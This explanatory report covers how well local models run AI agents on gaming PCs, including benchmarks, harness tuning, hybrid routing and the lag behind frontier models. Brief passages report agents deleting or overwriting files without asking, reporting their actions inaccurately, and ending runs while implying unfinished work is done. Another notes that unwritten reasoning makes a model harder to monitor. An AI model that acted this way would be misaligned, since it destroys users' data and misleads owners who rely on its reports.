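Small models have particular trouble with long projects. AA-Briefcase tests models on knowledge work that would take people several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Graders compare the results in pairs and rate the models on an Elo scale, as in chess. Qwen3.8-27B, which can run at home, has a rating of 1391, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1812 in October. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Qwen3.8-27B's work about 8% of the time, though the test changed slightly between the two ratings.

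Another example is Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a February 2026 model that fits on a 24 GB card, finished with $463, a loss of $37, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The best model finished with $16,843. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, the Qwen model scores 144 and the best model scores 173.

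Frontier models also do poorly on the hardest long tasks. In November, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test with tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Each task has an eight-hour limit. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%. Safety filters limited Opus and GPT-6 Astra in some fields, so their scores may somewhat understate their abilities.

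The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.4% on GDPx. It scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 12 points more than Qwen3.8-27B, so the smaller Qwen model would probably have scored less than 5% on GDPx. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks. Artificial Analysis also has a legal-work test, Harvey LAB-AA, but lists no result for Qwen3.8-27B.

Researchers often express an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Thinking Machines gives a horizon of 37 seconds for a research version of Inkling 2 Mini, but this isn't comparable because it covers problems the model solves without writing out any reasoning. That horizon rose from 16 seconds to 37 when the developers increased the number of passes through the middle layers from one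 to three. The model's 48.2% score on DeepSWE indicates that it can do much longer tasks with written reasoning and tools.

An agent that can reason without writing could also be harder to check, because its owner sees less of how it reached a decision. In tests of its own model, Thinking Machines found that the written reasoning became shorter with more passes but stayed readable, and that results on tests for hidden malicious behaviour did not clearly worsen.

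Thinking Machines warns that Inkling 2 Mini, when used as an agent, may delete or overwrite files without asking, report its actions inaccurately and get stuck in loops, especially when debugging code. The company recommends limiting the number of steps the agent can take and asking for the owner's confirmation before any that might be irreversible. This warning is a useful supplement to the benchmark scores, which don't distinguish between an agent that failed a task by giving up and one that failed by erasing a folder.

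### The time it takes to get these scores

Qwen3.8-27B gets its best results by writing out a great deal of reasoning, and its scores don't reflect how long this takes on a home PC. Artificial Analysis reports the model's average time per task at four reasoning settings on Alibaba's hosted service. From these times and the generation speeds, we can calculate how many tokens the model wrote and how long the same text would take at home. The last two columns assume 55 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and 38 on an RTX 3090, which testers measured with earlier 27B models.

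| Reasoning setting | Index, version 5.0.2 | Tokens written per task | RTX 5090 | RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high (the default) | 20 | about 111,000 | 34 min | 49 min |
| Medium | 18 | about 88,000 | 27 min | 39 min |
| Low | 16 | about 80,000 | 24 min | 35 min |
| Off | 10 | about 45,000 | 14 min | 20 min |

These times don't include reading prompts or running tools, but speculative decoding could shorten them considerably. The low reasoning setting keeps most of the quality and takes about a quarter less time than the default. Turning reasoning off halves the score, so it makes sense only for very simple jobs.

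Memory is also an obstacle at the default setting. Qwen3.8-27B normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the context, and a 24 GB card running the 4-bit version has room for about 89,000 tokens. The model writes more than that on an average task from the index, and the agent also has to read files and web pages. The harness would have to remove or summarise some of the earlier text, which was seldom necessary in the tests at 256K tokens.

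Even a small request can take a long time. Willison asked the model for a single drawing in SVG, a format that describes images in text. According to Qubrid AI, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before producing 3,223 tokens of output. At 55 tokens per second, this would take nearly eight minutes.

The amount of text also affects what people pay to rent the model from a host. At Alibaba's prices, an average task from the index costs $3.53 with Qwen3.8-27B. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55. So renting a home-size model is poor value for difficult work. On the owner's own card, the electricity for a half-hour task costs only a few cents, so the main drawbacks are the wait and the lower chance of success.

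### What a PC with 8 to 12 GB can do

Most gaming PCs have cards with 12 GB or less, which can't hold any of the four leading models. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*, the 3-bit version of Inkling 2 Mini needs 13 to 15 GB. It would fit on a 16 GB card but leave little room for context. 2-bit and 1-bit versions also exist, but such heavy compression has made smaller models useless as agents.

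An 8 GB card can run Qwen3.5 4B. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* (2026) republished the model's Artificial Analysis scores in May, and Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) gives the scores of Qwen3.6 27B from nine days earlier. The dates suggest that both sets of scores come from the same version of the index, and that it is older than the versions discussed above.

| Spring 2026 scores | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.6 27B |
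|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 27.1 | 45.8 |
| Coding Index | 17.5 | 36.5 |
| Agentic Index | 55.2 | 64.5 |

The small model scores less than half as high as the larger one on coding but 86% as high on agent tasks. It also answered 77.1% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Choosing the right tool for a simple request is evidently easier for a model than writing a program. The older tests may understate the gap here too, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B.

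An 8 GB card limits an agent more than these scores suggest, because its context window has room for only roughly 12,000 to 15,000 tokens, enough for a few emails or a short document. The agent is best suited to jobs with few steps and an obvious result, such as sorting messages into folders, copying the total from an invoice into a spreadsheet or drafting a short reply. Errors will still be common, as they were for the somewhat larger models that Prejzner tested.

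A 12 GB card can run a 9B model with a context of 75,000 tokens or more, enough to read several documents. If the PC also has 32 GB of system memory, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a better option. In Alibaba's tests, it scored 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the much slower Gemma 4 31B scored 52.0. For many owners of mid-range gaming PCs, more system memory would improve an agent more than a slightly faster card with the same 12 GB.

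## Why does an agent get worse when a local model replaces a hosted one?

An agent usually gets worse when its owner swaps a hosted model for a local one because the local model is weaker and the harness's prompts and tools suit the hosted model better. OpenJarvis, a project from Stanford and Lambda, measured both effects. In May 2026, Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported that replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B lowered the scores of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent by 25 to 39 percentage points. They then recovered more than half of the loss by changing the software around the same 9B model.

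### The swap experiment

The researchers used two benchmarks. PinchBench, designed for OpenClaw, has 23 tasks, such as handling email, managing a calendar and writing code. GAIA tests general assistants, and the researchers used 50 of its questions, which require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The table gives average scores over five runs. For the last column, the researchers used OpenJarvis and tuned its prompts, tools and runtime settings without changing the model.

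| Harness | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B, harness unchanged | Qwen3.5-9B with OpenJarvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | PinchBench | 96.0% | 62.3% | 88.4% |
| OpenClaw | GAIA | 58.0% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent | PinchBench | 93.5% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| Hermes Agent | GAIA | 55.1% | 22.4% | 40.8% |

OpenJarvis recovered 77% of the loss on PinchBench and about 57% on GAIA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues think GAIA recovered less because its questions require more reasoning than a 9B model can do in any configuration.

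These percentages may overstate how much of the loss came from a poor fit, because Opus kept the original harness. In a separate comparison, Opus running in OpenJarvis scored 100% on PinchBench and 62.0% on GAIA, so the new software seems to help a hosted model slightly too. That comparison also gives Qwen3.5-9B a PinchBench score of 96.8%, not 88.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the drop after the swap, but they make the exact share that OpenJarvis recovered uncertain.

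The researchers ran the 9B model at 16 bits, so its weights alone took up about 18 GB. Someone with a 12 GB graphics card would need a compressed version, which might do slightly worse. Performance would probably drop less if a larger local model replaced the hosted one. Within OpenJarvis, Qwen3.5-27B scored 50.4% on GAIA, compared with 35.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Prompts and tools that suit another model

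Developers adjust a harness's prompts and tool descriptions until the agent works well with a particular model. A strong hosted model can work out what a vague tool description means or plan a task from a one-line request, but a small model often needs the plan and the rules spelled out.

Small models also fail in different ways. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on seven kinds of office and programming work. Ministral 3 8B sometimes struggled with the file-editing tools. Qwen3-Coder-30B occasionally wrote its tool calls in XML when the harness expected JSON, a different text format.

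Choosing the right tool is often harder than writing the call correctly. *AgentFlux* (Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing a tool from choosing its inputs. In its tests, OpenAI's hosted GPT-5-mini made one or both of these decisions for Qwen2.5-7B, an older local model. The score is the share of the expected tool results that the agent obtained in 50 file-handling tasks.

| Who chooses the tool | Who writes the inputs | Score |
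|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 88.5% |

A long list of tools makes it harder for a model to choose the right one. When Kadekodi and colleagues added tools for two other applications, the list grew from 12 to 30 tools, and their descriptions took up 9,800 tokens, more than twice as many as the task itself. The local model's score on the same tasks fell from 16% to 10.4%. An owner who connects an agent to every available service may therefore make it worse at using all of them.

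A long record causes similar trouble later in a task. The model may overlook an instruction from the start, miss a relevant result or repeat an action that already failed. Yang and colleagues found these problems less common than others. Of the harness changes that worked, 33% addressed long contexts, while 81% addressed failures to follow instructions, 81% missing knowledge and 62% tool use.

Small models also often stop before they have done the work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models small enough for an 8 GB card on 18 tasks, using five harnesses. Each task required the agent to produce certain files. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent produced none of them, and 85 of those runs ended normally. An owner who relied on the agent's closing message could easily think the work was done.

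The choice of harness made a large difference in these tests. Qwen3.5 4B scored 0.97 out of 1 with Mingbird, a harness for small models that Wang and Huang built. It scored 0.89 with the minimal harness pi, 0.72 with goose, 0.63 with OpenCode and 0.15 with mini-swe-agent. The last score mostly reflects a reply format that none of the small models handled well, but even without it, the same model's scores differed by up to 0.34 between harnesses. Mingbird's first place calls for some caution because its developers ran the tests, but pi, a simple program by someone else, came close.

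### How small errors add up

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks. A task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never recovers from an error.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
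| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A 2-point difference per step becomes a 39-point difference over 50 steps, so a local model can seem almost as good as a hosted one in a short trial and then fail at much longer jobs. We can't tell how much of the OpenJarvis gap comes from errors compounding this way, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't report error rates per step.

Recovery changes the result considerably. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of success becomes

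[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and repairs half of its errors completes 47% of 50-step tasks. If it repairs 80% of its errors, it completes 74%. If it repairs two out of three, it does as well as an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs none. These figures don't count the extra steps that repairs take, and they don't apply to irreversible mistakes.

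Errors in real tasks also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets 94% of steps right in the other half. Its average reliability is still 97%, but it completes 52% of its 50-step tasks, compared with 22% if the errors were spread evenly. However, clustering makes recovery harder, because a model that misunderstands a tool is likely to misuse it again.

Breaking such loops is one of the most useful things a harness can do. When Wang and Huang removed a Mingbird rule that blocks repeated tool calls, the average score of their smallest model, with 0.75 billion parameters, fell by 0.41, and the model produced no output in 8 of the 18 tasks. Mingbird's checks for finished work, which Wang and Huang had expected to matter most, made no clear difference to the scores.

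Hosted models get stuck too. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano repeating their reasoning after a tool failed. Both recovered when the harness detected the loop and restarted the step with less reasoning. The reminder that Jang and colleagues gave their compressed Gemma model after each failed call worked in a similar way.

### Fitting the harness to the model

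Better prompts are the easiest fix, but they help only a little. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried two automatic prompt optimisers, DSPy and GEPA, on local models and gained about 5 points on average. Kadekodi and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 6 to 10 points when they named the right tools and inputs in the request.

Changing the tools and the loop as well can help far more. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a hosted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read records of failed runs and rewrote the harness for each combination of task and local model, leaving the local models' weights unchanged. The table shows average scores over all seven tasks.

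| Model | General harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 89.7% | not tested |

In one task, an agent had to review a company's equipment requests and keep each department within its budget. The adapted harness gave Gemma a fixed plan, removed tools it didn't need and blocked any message identical to one it had just sent. Gemma's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the hosted model's 97.3%. In another task, the agent had to find anomalies in sensor data. Gemini cut the list of more than 40 tools to seven, wrote a simpler tool for querying the database and added the database's naming rules to the prompt. Gemma's score rose from 5.0% to 99.4%.

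Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-Coder-30B both fit on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, so these results are relevant to gaming PCs. However, Yang and colleagues priced the models as hosted services and didn't test 4-bit versions. The 8B model gained much less and stayed at zero on two tasks. A harness can supply a plan or a missing fact, but it can't make up for a model's inability to write good code.

The tasks were also unusually favourable. Each consisted of many similar cases with a clear right answer, whereas a personal agent might sort email and then plan a trip. When Yang and colleagues mixed more workflows into two of the tasks, the average score with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. Changes that suited one model also did not transfer cleanly to another, so an owner who upgrades to a new model may have to adapt the harness again.

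*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It examines whether a tuned harness lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve sometimes. A tuned harness could beat stronger interventions when the agent had one attempt, but could do worse than them when it had several. Results on hard tasks were also weak, even though the average improved. For routine jobs, greater reliability is still worth having, because most owners want the task done the first time.

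### Searching over the whole configuration

OpenJarvis automates the fitting and extends it to the model itself. The hosted model that does the tuning groups the agent's past failures by cause and proposes changes to the model and its settings, the runner, the agent's prompts and loop, or the tools and memory. OpenJarvis tests each change on held-out examples and keeps it only if the targeted group of failures improves and no other group gets worse by more than 1%. The search ends after five rounds without improvement or when the budget runs out.

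The next table shows scores for eight benchmarks. "After search" gives the best result from three hosted models that took turns as the designer.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B, before search | Qwen3.5-9B, after search | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCall-15 (single tool calls) | 53.3 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| PinchBench (office tasks) | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.9 | 48.5 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
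| τ-Bench V2 (customer service) | 89.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support) | 89.4 | 75.3 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| GAIA (general questions) | 62.0 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 55.0 |
| DeepResearchBench (research reports) | 90.1 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 80.5 |
| LiveResearchBench (research reports) | 90.0 | 77.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Average | 83.5 | 67.4 | 82.3 | 80.3 |

The paper's main claim, that local configurations come within 3.2 points of the best hosted model on average, is based on Qwen3.5-122B, which would need about 74 GB of memory at 4 bits, far more than any gaming card has. The abstract attributes this result to the search, but the score appears to predate it. The claim that local models match or beat hosted ones on four of the eight benchmarks also depends on choosing the best local model separately for each benchmark.

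The result for the 9B model is more impressive and more relevant to a gaming PC. It gained 14.9 points on average and finished 1.2 points behind Opus, though it trailed by 11 points on programming and 15 on GAIA. Smaller models gained as much or more in most cases. Qwen3.5-4B rose 22.9 points, from 34.8 to 57.6.

Local models will probably do worse at home than they did in the paper. Saad-Falcon and colleagues searched for a local configuration separately for each benchmark, but did no such search for the hosted models. Some of the hosted scores are also suspiciously low, which they attribute to incomplete connections between those models and the test tools. GPT-5-mini graded part of the work, and nobody checked its grades against those of human judges. The paper also doesn't test whether a configuration tuned for one benchmark improves the others.

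The search also depends on the hosted models it is meant to help replace. It cost about $15.60 per benchmark, which is modest for someone who uses the agent daily. But the owner also needs example tasks with known answers, and many personal tasks have none. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models, so owners would have to check whether a search that retrains the local model is allowed. OpenJarvis can use a larger local model as the designer instead, but its main experiments didn't measure how well that works.

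### Training the model to choose tools

Kadekodi and colleagues tried to fix poor tool choice by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular job. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They trained one adapter only to choose the tool and a separate one for each tool to write its inputs. GPT-5-mini produced the examples, starting from 1,000 requests per tool.

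On the file tasks, the score of Qwen2.5-7B rose in three stages:

- It started at 10.4% with all 30 tools in the prompt.
- It rose to 16% when the model first chose an application and then saw only that application's tools.
- Ordinary fine-tuning, with one adapter for everything, raised it to 39%, and the separate adapters raised it to 61.5%.

This large gain mostly brings an old model up to the level of newer ones. Qwen3-14B scored 62.6% on the same tasks without fine-tuning, although reasoning models like it took 10 to 20 times as long. GPT-5-mini scored 88.4%. The tests left out requests to write files, so they don't show whether the trained agent would make fewer damaging mistakes.

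Each new tool needs its own adapter, and the adapter that chooses between tools must be retrained. Kadekodi and colleagues say that this takes less than 10 hours in total and that popular applications rarely add tools. This is practical for a company that sells an agent with a fixed set of tools, but much less so for an owner who likes to try new ones. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to keep training a 7B model on a 24 GB card while its owner uses it, but the paper's main results are about waiting times and memory, not whether the agent completes more tasks.

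### Sending the hard steps to a hosted model

A hybrid agent can avoid much of the loss if only a few steps are too difficult for the local model. Suppose a 50-step task has 43 easy steps, which the local model gets right 99.5% of the time, and 7 hard ones, which it gets right 85% of the time. If the agent can't recover from mistakes, the local model alone completes 26% of such tasks. Using a hosted model that gets each of the 7 hard steps right 99% of the time raises that to 75%.

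The proportion of hard steps in this example comes from *AgentRouter* (2026), which tested a program that chooses a model for each step. Only 14.2% of the steps needed a frontier model. The mixed system kept 97.3% of the quality of using a frontier model for every step and cost 71.8% less. But its cheaper models include one with 70 billion parameters, which is too large for a gaming card, so an agent with a home model would probably have to send more steps to a hosted model.

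The router also has to identify which steps are hard. AgentRouter chose the right level for 76.4% of medium-difficulty steps, and most of its errors on those steps sent them to a stronger model than necessary, which protects quality but costs more. The opposite error leaves hard steps with the local model, and a single bad step can ruin the task.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) tested a router that decides after every step whether the local model seems too uncertain to continue. In 100 simulated tasks with calendars, email and files, the agent completed 69% when it sent 30% of its actions to a stronger model, compared with 48% when it used the local model alone. When the same share of actions was sent at random, it completed 60%, so more than half of the gain came from using the stronger model more often. The result supports step-by-step routing, but it is weak evidence of how much a 27B model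 would gain from a frontier one, because the local model had 1.5 billion parameters, the stronger one had only 7 billion, and tasks averaged four steps.

Another option is to divide the work by role. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a phone agent built from several cooperating models. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro in the central role and using an 8B model for all the others caused no significant drop in success. But the cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12, which suggests that the hosted model still handled most of the processing. Any mix of local and hosted models also gives up some privacy.

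### One attempt on an RTX 4090

The settings of a model runner can also make a local agent seem worse than it is, as one blogger's attempt to replace a hosted coding agent shows. *Asking Claude to Help Me Replace Claude* describes zachoverzero's two days of work on a PC with a single 24 GB RTX 4090, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, llama.cpp and the harness pi. This is one person's experience, and Claude wrote the post.

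The agent worked, but it often paused for two minutes before it began to answer. The runner had divided its cache into four parts, and a follow-up question could be assigned to a part that didn't hold the earlier conversation, so the model had to read the whole conversation again. An old setting also kept the model's experts in system memory to make room for a context of a million tokens, although the average conversation used fewer than 30,000.

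zachoverzero solved the problem by switching to a single 262,144-token cache and moving the experts back onto the card. Generation sped up from an estimated 30–50 tokens per second to 150–200, and follow-up answers began almost at once. The model and its cache then filled 22.8 of the card's 24 GB.

zachoverzero also built three small debugging exercises to compare models and harnesses but published no scores, so the post gives no measure of how well the local agent codes. The plan was to give it the easiest 70% of the work, such as renaming functions and searching through files, and to keep paying for Claude for the rest.

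## How soon do datacenter abilities reach home PCs?

On public benchmarks, the best models that run on a gaming card match hosted models that came out roughly 5 to 11 months earlier. The delay is longer for difficult or unfamiliar work and may exceed a year. These estimates apply to cards with 24 to 32 GB of memory, which few gaming PC owners have.

### The estimate from August 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It first calculated that, at 4 bits, the RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to 28B parameters and the RTX 5090 up to 40B. It then plotted the best scores of models below those sizes against their release dates, did the same for frontier models, and fitted a straight line to each group. The lag is the average time between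 the two lines reaching the same score.

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote on answers to their own questions) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, because developers can't tune a model in advance to questions that users make up. But home-size models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

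The estimate is weak evidence about agents. The tests mostly consisted of single questions, and the size limits assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens. An agent needs a much longer context, which leaves less memory for the model.

### The same comparison in 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (as of late November 2026) and *Our latest work* (as of early December) list no newer estimate for gaming cards. The table repeats the comparison with three 2026 models, using individual releases instead of trend lines.

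| Home-size model | Released | Hosted model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3 (March–April 2025) | 10–11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | GPT-5 at low reasoning (August 2025) | 8 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5 months or slightly more |

The first row uses Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The hosted version of the Qwen model scored 144.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 and o3 147.1. The Qwen model's margin of error runs from 141 to 151 points, so the true lag could be from 7 to 17 months.

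The second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), which gave both models 39 points. GPT-5 was stronger at higher settings, and an older model may have reached 39 points before GPT-5 did, so the lag behind the frontier could be longer than 8 months.

The third row is the least reliable because it depends on a comparison with another model. Willison noted that Qwen3.8-27B scored one point below the much larger GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on a slightly earlier version of that index.

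The apparent drop from 11 months to 5 is weak evidence that home models are catching up, because the rows use different tests and the August index understated the gap. We can't convert the current gap into months because most older hosted models have no scores on the harder tests that replaced that index.

### The lag for open-weight models of any size

With no limit on size, the best open-weight models are about four months behind frontier models. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier frontier models. It counted an open model as level with a hosted one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have a higher score, the lag is six months. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

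Other estimates are similar:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- The engineer Sebastian Raschka found lags of mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
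- Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

The cyber tests suggest the lag is longer for longer tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker because it is based on few such simulations.

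A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier has just advanced quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar verdict on Kimi K3, which succeeded GLM-5.2 as the leading open model.

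Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models of every size. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate how far open models are behind by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Some private testers run open models through outside hosts, which may degrade the models' performance and exaggerate the difference. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that an average can hide one very poor result, and mentions complaints that Alibaba tuned Qwen3.5 to benchmarks.

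If the same factor applied to home-size models, their lag would be 10 to 22 months. Home PCs would then match the best hosted models of November 2026 between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028, though on public tests they might appear to do so between spring and autumn 2027. Such forecasts are easy to get wrong. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that date by extending the trend of open models catching up, but on the day the best open model still trailed the best hosted one by 337 points to 368 on Raschka's tracker.

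### Why home-size models arrive later

The abilities of the leading open-weight models can reach a gaming card only after a developer trains a model perhaps 30 times smaller to do similar work. The smaller model may lack some of those abilities.

The size of this further delay depends on the measure. In February 2026, the best hosted model scored 156.6 on the ECI, the best open model 148.2 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 144.9. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 3.3-point gap between the best open model and Qwen represents about three months. However, the ECI includes few small models, and a better one may be missing from it.

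The difference is larger on the Progress Index, a newer index that Artificial Analysis keeps fixed so that scores stay comparable. Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)* gives 306 points to Nanbeige4.3-33B, the leading home-size model, and 303 to Qwen3.8-27B. Raschka uses the same index, and comparing the scores puts the best home-size model about as far behind the best open model as the best open model is behind the frontier.

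Mozilla also found a large gap. In its September report, the best open model that runs on one GPU scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, 23 points below the top score. The best that runs on one server was 10 points below the top. But the report probably left out Qwen3.8-27B, which had scored 52 two weeks before Mozilla's data ended.

### How developers make small models more capable

In **distillation**, a small model learns from a larger one, called the teacher. It can train on the teacher's complete answers or on the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show which other words would also have made sense. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, a same-size version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model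 scored 62%.

**More and better training data** also helps. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws suggested about 20 tokens of training text per parameter as the best use of a fixed training budget. Recent open models use about 20 times as much, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter. For a 27B model, that is nearly 11 trillion tokens. Training a larger model on less text could give a better result for the same training budget, but the smaller model costs less to run. Developers also filter out poor text and add exercises written by stronger models.

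**Reinforcement learning** strengthens the behavior that led to good scores on practice tasks, so a small model can improve without a teacher model that can already solve them.

### How fast models are shrinking

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly ability per parameter grows. The researchers trained a series of reference models and calculated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model. They divided that size by the model's actual size to get its "capability density", so a 3B model that performs like a 6B reference model has a density of 2. The density of the best open models doubled about every 3.3 months, a 12.4-fold increase per year.

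At that rate, a 27B model should take 16 months to match a 753B one. Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2, a 753B model, in about two months. Either models are now shrinking much faster or, more likely, the August index left out much of what the larger model could do.

Tunguz, an investor, claims an even faster rate. He says the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o on a short programming test fell 450-fold in 23 months, or by half every 2.6 months. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, so the starting point is a guess, and one easy test is a poor measure of general ability.

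Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the training computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong analysis, estimates a 60-fold annual cut when developers are catching up with an ability that already exists.

The densing law is closer to the higher estimate. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. A 12.4-fold fall in parameters would therefore reduce computation 154-fold if tokens per parameter stayed the same. In open models that ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year, so the net reduction is about 50-fold.

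The two estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI studied frontier models, which have no stronger model to learn from. A developer who is catching up can distill a stronger model, and the calculation leaves out what it took to train that model. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison, as a comment on the 60-fold claim points out, because some of their results come from extra computation at run time. On a home PC, that extra computation makes the owner wait longer.

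### How many facts fit in 27 billion parameters

Factual knowledge is probably the firmest limit on small models. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much the models could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

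A 27B model could therefore store at most

27 billion × 2 bits = 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB

of facts. A date of birth within the past two centuries takes about 16 bits, so this is enough for over 3 billion such dates, not counting the names that go with them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that even a 7B model could hold more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Real models fall well short of this limit. Many facts appear only a few times in the training text, and the same weights also have to hold languages, programming and other skills. Quantisation may reduce the capacity too. In the experiments, 8-bit models kept their full capacity, but 4-bit models kept only 0.7 bits per parameter, which would leave a 27B model with 2.4 GB. The experiments used small models filled to capacity, so a real 4-bit model may lose much less.

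The densing law can't hold for long if it applies to facts as well as skills. After two more years, a 27B model would have to match a current model with 4.2 trillion parameters, which could store about 1,000 GB. Skills may compress much further, because one method can solve many problems, but each unrelated fact needs its own space. Web search can make up for only some of the missing facts.

### What else could slow the trend

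Long tasks need a lot of computation at run time, and demand for that computation is growing faster than home hardware is improving. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' output was growing fivefold a year. On an RTX 5090, Qwen3.8-27B already takes about 34 minutes to generate the text for an average task on the current Intelligence Index. Five times as much text would take almost three hours on the same card.

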